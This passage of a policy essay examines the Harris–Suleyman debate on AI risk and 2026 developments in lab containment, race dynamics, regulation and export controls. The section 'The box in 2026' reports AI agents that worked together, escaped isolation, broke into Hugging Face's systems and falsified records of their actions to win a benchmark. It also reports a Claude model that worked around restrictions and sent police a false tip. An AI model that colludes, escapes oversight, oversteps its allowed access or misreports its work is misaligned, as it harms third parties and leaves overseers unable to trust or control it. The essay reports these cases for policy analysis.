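These arguments show that training may fail to produce the goals developers intend. They don't show how often it will fail, or that the result would be as bad as Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harris can fairly call the existence of the risk self-evident, but not its size.

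ACI also makes it harder to separate the two dangers. An AI that passed Suleyman's test of making a million dollars online would have most of the skills needed to earn money for its own purposes. By September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*, Suleyman was telling the BBC that companies should not design AIs to set their own goals or acquire money and assets.

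### The box in 2026

During 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had acted outside the limits of tests. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to score as highly as possible on a benchmark. The agents were supposedly sealed off from one another, but they worked together, reached the live internet, broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face, and falsified records of what they had done.

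The cases Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) did less damage. Its AI model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a site about unsolved murders, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

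Both companies then moved closer to isolating their models. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused its frontier training after another model gained limited internet access in September, and reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that this training now runs without live access. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) reported that employees considered some models too powerful to release. So people in laboratories now repeatedly face the decision that Harris thought they had missed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how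 much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Isolating an AI system for a time can be useful in itself. InternetUA reported that more than 100 technology companies had proposed giving cybersecurity specialists access to the most powerful systems before their official release, so that the specialists could prepare for attacks.

The same events give little reason to trust isolating AI as a safeguard. The companies cut off internet access after their models had already misused it, and OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was meant to hold them. Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to persuade its guards to let it out, but these agents were not superintelligent and escaped through weaknesses in software. Isolation also ends when a company releases a model, since customers want agents that can use the internet. And a rule inside two American companies doesn't bind anyone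 who publishes open models elsewhere.

The incidents partly fit what each man emphasized in 2023. They involved ordinary agents doing practical work online, the kind of system Suleyman wanted people to watch, with no sudden intelligence explosion. But the agents broke in to get a high score, without any criminal telling them to, which is much closer to the danger that worried Harris.

### Suleyman's change of emphasis

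In August 2025 Suleyman began warning about "seemingly conscious AI", systems that convincingly appear conscious but are not. Fortune (2025) reported that he called their arrival "inevitable and unwelcome". The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that companies should avoid them but replied that they were a design choice, not inevitable. Seth's objection also applies to a law of technological spread, which can make a company's decisions look like events nobody controls.

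That November Suleyman formed Microsoft's superintelligence team to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that works for people and stays within limits they set. By September 2026 he was calling control of an AI more capable than all of humanity an "immense challenge, far greater than anything we've ever faced". He told the BBC that developers risked "seeding a new silicon species" that might compete with people for resources.

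Suleyman mainly criticized Anthropic. The company trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which says Anthropic is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman argues that this reasoning is circular, because Anthropic teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its own moral status, Claude repeats that uncertainty to users, and people then take its words as evidence of an inner life. He thinks that consciousness probably requires a living body, and that an AI trained to believe it has rights may be impossible to control. On this point he had come to agree with Seth, since he blamed Anthropic's choices and asked the industry to make different ones.

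The circularity argument is strong, because a model's statements about itself tell us very little if a company trained it to make them. But the argument doesn't show that AI is certainly not conscious, which Suleyman asserts at the start of his essay before conceding that the science is unsettled. There is less evidence for his claim about control. He doesn't suggest that OpenAI's agents believed they had rights when they broke out, and he asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if they had. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, November 2026). Suleyman also objects that Anthropic invites Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help the company. But a model can refuse a task without resisting shutdown, and some refusals would protect the public from the misuse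 he feared in 2023.

Suleyman has a commercial interest in the dispute. Constantin (2026) noted in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, and that Suleyman had said in June that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it paid for Anthropic's models.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct the same month. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. This addresses the behaviour Anthropic found in Claude. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to apply a revised version from 2027, so there was no evidence that its models would follow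 the code.

It is unclear how much Suleyman changed his mind. He told Harris in 2023 that he cared deeply about existential risk, and he still campaigns against misuse. He may have decided that systems he once thought distant were now close, and in his essay he treats the OpenAI breach as proof of what agents can already do. But he had formed the superintelligence team and begun to warn about machines that seem conscious well before that breach.

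In November 2026 Suleyman discussed a future of vastly greater intelligence with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *On the Eve of Abundance*, an article in The Humanist Review, which Microsoft publishes. The two had debated how to control AI for The Economist in 2023. On Harris's question of whether it was already too late, Harari said in August 2026 that AI might well surpass people within ten years and take control if the race continued, but that states could still prevent this if they acted at once. He added that the heads of AI companies often call the loss of control inevitable, which relieves them of responsibility for it.

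## Whether racing companies and states can be restrained

Harris did not expect anyone to stop the development of AI, however worried they were. He told Suleyman that "there really is no brake to pull", because the incentives meant people were going to build it. They would have to "repair the rocket as it's taking off". He knew that some people wanted a moratorium but saw "no getting off this ride at the moment".

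Strong incentives alone do not rule out restraint. Oil companies made money from leaded petrol for decades, and governments banned it anyway. But a country that banned leaded petrol did not fall behind its rivals, whereas a country or company that slows its AI work might. Harris's claim therefore depends on the race between developers.

### Two developers who would both rather slow down

Suppose developers A and B must each choose between slowing down for safety and racing ahead. The numbers measure how good each outcome would be for each developer.

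| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both would rather get 3 each by slowing down than 1 each by racing. But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each.

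Racing always gains a developer one point, so a penalty will deter racing if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch every breach, but it must be more than 4 if they catch one in four.

Inspection can work even without a penalty if developers face the choice repeatedly. Suppose the scores are monthly, and each developer promises to slow down for as long as the other does. If both keep the promise for a year, each gets 36. If A secretly races for *k* months before B finds out and starts racing too, A gets 4*k* + (12 − *k*), or 12 + 3*k*, and comes out ahead only if the cheating stays secret for more than eight months. If a short lead could decide everything, racing alone might be worth 20 a month. A would then get 12 + 19*k* and come out ahead after little more than five weeks, so inspectors have to work much faster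 when developers believe that the winner will take all.

### Suleyman's own part in the race

Suleyman accepted Harris's premise. He told Harris that states wanted commercial and military strength, that scientists had a "huge drive to explore and invent", and that the profit incentive was "phenomenal". Suleyman and Bhaskar call their chapter on the subject "Unstoppable Incentives". One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen in May 2017. Two months later, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, Suleyman thinks a complete halt to technological progress is neither feasible nor practical.

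Suleyman's own company, Inflection, was also in the race. Listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast repeatedly asked how he could write a book that recommended buying time while his company built one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection was training models on 6,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and would have 22,000 by December 2023. He expected to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months.

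Suleyman said that large models were not dangerous in themselves, because the main threat came from the spread of power to many people. He also said that others would build the models if he didn't.

Suleyman's first answer conflicts with his own account of how technology spreads. If open models soon catch up with the frontier, a company that advances the frontier also gives everyone the same abilities sooner. His second answer is A's reasoning in the example. It may well have been true of Inflection, which had 40 employees, but every developer can say the same, including those who would prefer everyone to slow down. It is a good argument for a rule that binds them all, and Suleyman told Wiblin that regulation was how things would really change. He added that taking part had given him influence, since Inflection was one of seven companies that had agreed to voluntary safety commitments at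 the White House.

Suleyman also promised to step back from autonomy and from AI that can repeatedly improve itself when that became necessary. He said Inflection was working on neither and was not trying to build a superintelligence. Two years later he was leading Microsoft's superintelligence team.

Suleyman's experience at Google helps explain why he looked to the law. He spent two years setting up an outside ethics board, whose nine members could not block a technology and saw only what the company showed them. It collapsed within a week of its announcement in 2019, after a campaign against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then backed away from a bolder plan to make DeepMind a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Suleyman said of outside oversight, "Naturally, power doesn't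 want that."

### The ten steps

The last full chapter of *The Coming Wave* sets out ten steps toward containment:

1. a much larger programme of technical safety research
2. audits of AI systems and their makers
3. the use of choke points to buy time
4. critics who build technology themselves
5. companies with purposes besides profit
6. governments that understand technology and regulate it
7. treaties and alliances between states
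8. a culture in which developers admit their failures
9. public movements that demand change
10. the narrow path, on which all the other steps have to work together

Audits, choke points, government licences and alliances bear most directly on the race.

Audits would let rivals see what the others are doing, and Suleyman's conversation with Wiblin shows why they might need to. Wiblin understood that Anthropic avoided being the first to train a more powerful model, so as not to intensify the race. Suleyman said this was not true. He was also sceptical of Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. A laboratory head who does not believe what the others say in public will not put much trust in their promises to slow down.

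Suleyman wanted the law to require "scale audits", in which companies would disclose the size of their latest models. He also wanted legal limits on harmful abilities, such as coaching people to make biological weapons, and a ban on using AI models for electioneering. He had doubts about academic auditors because they might later take what they had learned to a competitor. He preferred the security testing firms that companies already pay to attack their systems, because these firms depend on keeping secrets but can still state publicly whether a company meets a standard. None of these rules would limit how fast a company trained its next model, though scale audits would make such a limit enforceable if governments agreed on one.

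A choke point is a stage of the supply chain that few firms control. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States began to use this concentration against China in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips. Suleyman called the controls "a declaration of economic war". He estimated that the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China in 2023, slowed Chinese developers by 30 to 50 per cent, and said they could compensate by buying 50 per cent more chips. That would offset a slowdown of a third, but they would need twice as many chips to offset a slowdown of half.

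He expected the United States to refuse China the next generation of chips altogether, which would "really slow them down". Washington has since been less consistent than that. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The controls have probably cost Chinese laboratories time, but not enough to put them out of the race. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on an independent index in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

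Export controls also make racing harder for the targeted country without giving the country that imposes them a reason to stop. To slow everyone, the countries that control the supply would have to limit their own companies too, and they may prefer to keep the advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, for example, a speaker advises European leaders to "double down" on companies like ASML as a source of sovereignty.

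Licensing would go further than audits, because a regulator could refuse permission before a model existed. Suleyman and Bhaskar propose that only certified developers who meet binding safety standards should build the most advanced systems. But they also think regulation is too slow to be enough on its own, as SuperSummary notes in its account of chapter 13.

A licence in one country does not bind developers in another, so the book also calls for treaties. It suggests starting with an international AI Audit Authority, which would establish how large models were and when they crossed capability thresholds. This would provide the inspection that the two developers need. The book cites the 1995 protocol against laser weapons designed to blind soldiers as a precedent for treaties, but it is not a very encouraging one. Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, and they could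 keep lasers for every other purpose, whereas a limit on frontier AI would deny states something they badly want.

### Regulatory capture

Rules that restrain a whole industry can also protect its leading companies. A $10 million licence would be a small expense for Microsoft but might put a new competitor out of business, so a large company may welcome it. When the head of an AI company asks for regulation, critics who suspect regulatory capture attribute the request to self-interest.

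Suleyman's closest public reply concerned limits on open models. He admitted his conflict of interest, said he was sincere, and hoped that people without such a conflict would make the same argument. Wiblin, who does not run an AI company, told him he was right, and agreement from disinterested people is some evidence for the argument. Suleyman's sincerity is a weak answer, because a rule would harm small competitors just as much if its supporters meant well.

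The design of the rule matters more. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, argued for strict oversight of the most powerful systems but against similar standards for technology far below that level. New York has since limited its law on frontier AI to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold like this puts the burden on the largest companies, not on smaller ones as critics fear. But as costs fall, it will miss more of the dangerous models, as would a fixed limit on compute.

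### What has slowed anyone down

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, so Harris was wrong if he meant that no company would ever stop. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to Constantin, the company says the second pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both pauses were much shorter than the six months that the open letter of March 2023 had requested. OpenAI also decided when to stop and resume, so the pauses show that a leading company can slow down alone for two weeks, but not that it would do so for a year.

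The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This is what we would expect from the example of the two developers, where each does worst by slowing down while the other races. Anthropic did still delay the release of a model, though not its development. In April it kept Claude Mythos from the general public because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and gave access to companies that could use it to find and repair them.

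American state laws have mainly added reporting duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This requirement is close to Suleyman's second step. None of the three laws requires companies to ask permission before training a model.

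The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion might pay the maximum fine of €600 million to win a race, but losing the European market would be much harder to accept. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic formally, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the tests in question. The powers had not yet visibly slowed either company.

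The US federal government, by contrast, was resisting restraint. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. His condition about China follows the same reasoning that drives the race. Only an agreement that also bound China would meet it, and none exists.

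Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. There is no sign that restraint caused the slowdown. Such rapid growth becomes harder to sustain as the market gets larger.

The most ambitious proposal for restraint came on 30 November, when OpenAI's leaders used *People must remain in control of the future* to call for agreed limits on superintelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely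 words.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it would be a poor basis for a limit on its own. It depends on the text chosen for the test and does not measure what a model can do once it has been trained to use tools and pursue tasks. More seriously, as Constantin points out, the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. Inspection and a penalty would give the two developers a reason to slow down. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for public oversight. The new proposal, which also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", has not slowed anyone so far.

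### Harris in 2025 and 2026

In Making Sense's *More From Sam* (2025), recorded that December, Sam Harris still thought that stopping AI development was not "in the cards under any regime", but he now said that "we need to be able to hit the stop button somehow". He proposed that the world's democracies form an alliance strong enough to threaten China with "a plunge back into poverty" by taking back their supply chains, and also offer to solve global problems together. He blamed Trump "to an extraordinary degree" for the lack of such an alliance.

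This is close to Suleyman's programme, because it relies on alliances and choke points, and he counts the power to stop a technology as part of containment. The weakest part is the threat to ruin China's economy. China answered the chip controls with restrictions of its own, and the threat might convince its leaders that they had to win. Harris put the odds at 50–50 that the United States would bomb China if it learned that China had an unbeatable AI. That is only a guess, but if he is even roughly right, winning the race would be worth much less than the racers suppose.

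By April 2026, in a conversation with Tristan Harris (Making Sense, 2026), Sam Harris was describing a race in which a two-month lead might be enough "to basically win the world". He asked how anyone could become "slow and careful" under such conditions. Tristan Harris replied that a lead is no use to a country that cannot control what it has built, and pointed out that the United States had been first with social media and had harmed itself. He also thought rivals could cooperate on survival, and cited a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. Sam Harris agreed that there "has to be a carve out for the end of the world". The nuclear agreement was an easy case, however, because neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Restraining the AI race is harder because both countries want better AI.

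Sam Harris doubted that anything "short of something that's terrifying" would bring the two countries together, and said a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might be the best case. The response to Chernobyl gives this idea limited support. Within five months of the 1986 accident, states adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but a general convention on power station safety took another eight years. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage and still led OpenAI to pause, so companies do not need a catastrophe before they will act, though governments may need one before they sign a treaty.

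He also told Tristan Harris that, at least in America, the people whose minds would have to change could be counted on one or two hands. This is more hopeful than anything he said about the race in the public part of his conversation with Suleyman, but it is hard to reconcile with the absence of a brake. If incentives drive the race, a chief executive who has a change of heart will lose ground to those who have not, unless they all change course together and China does too. Sam Harris now says what a brake would consist of, which he did not do in 2023, but he is no more confident that anyone will build it.
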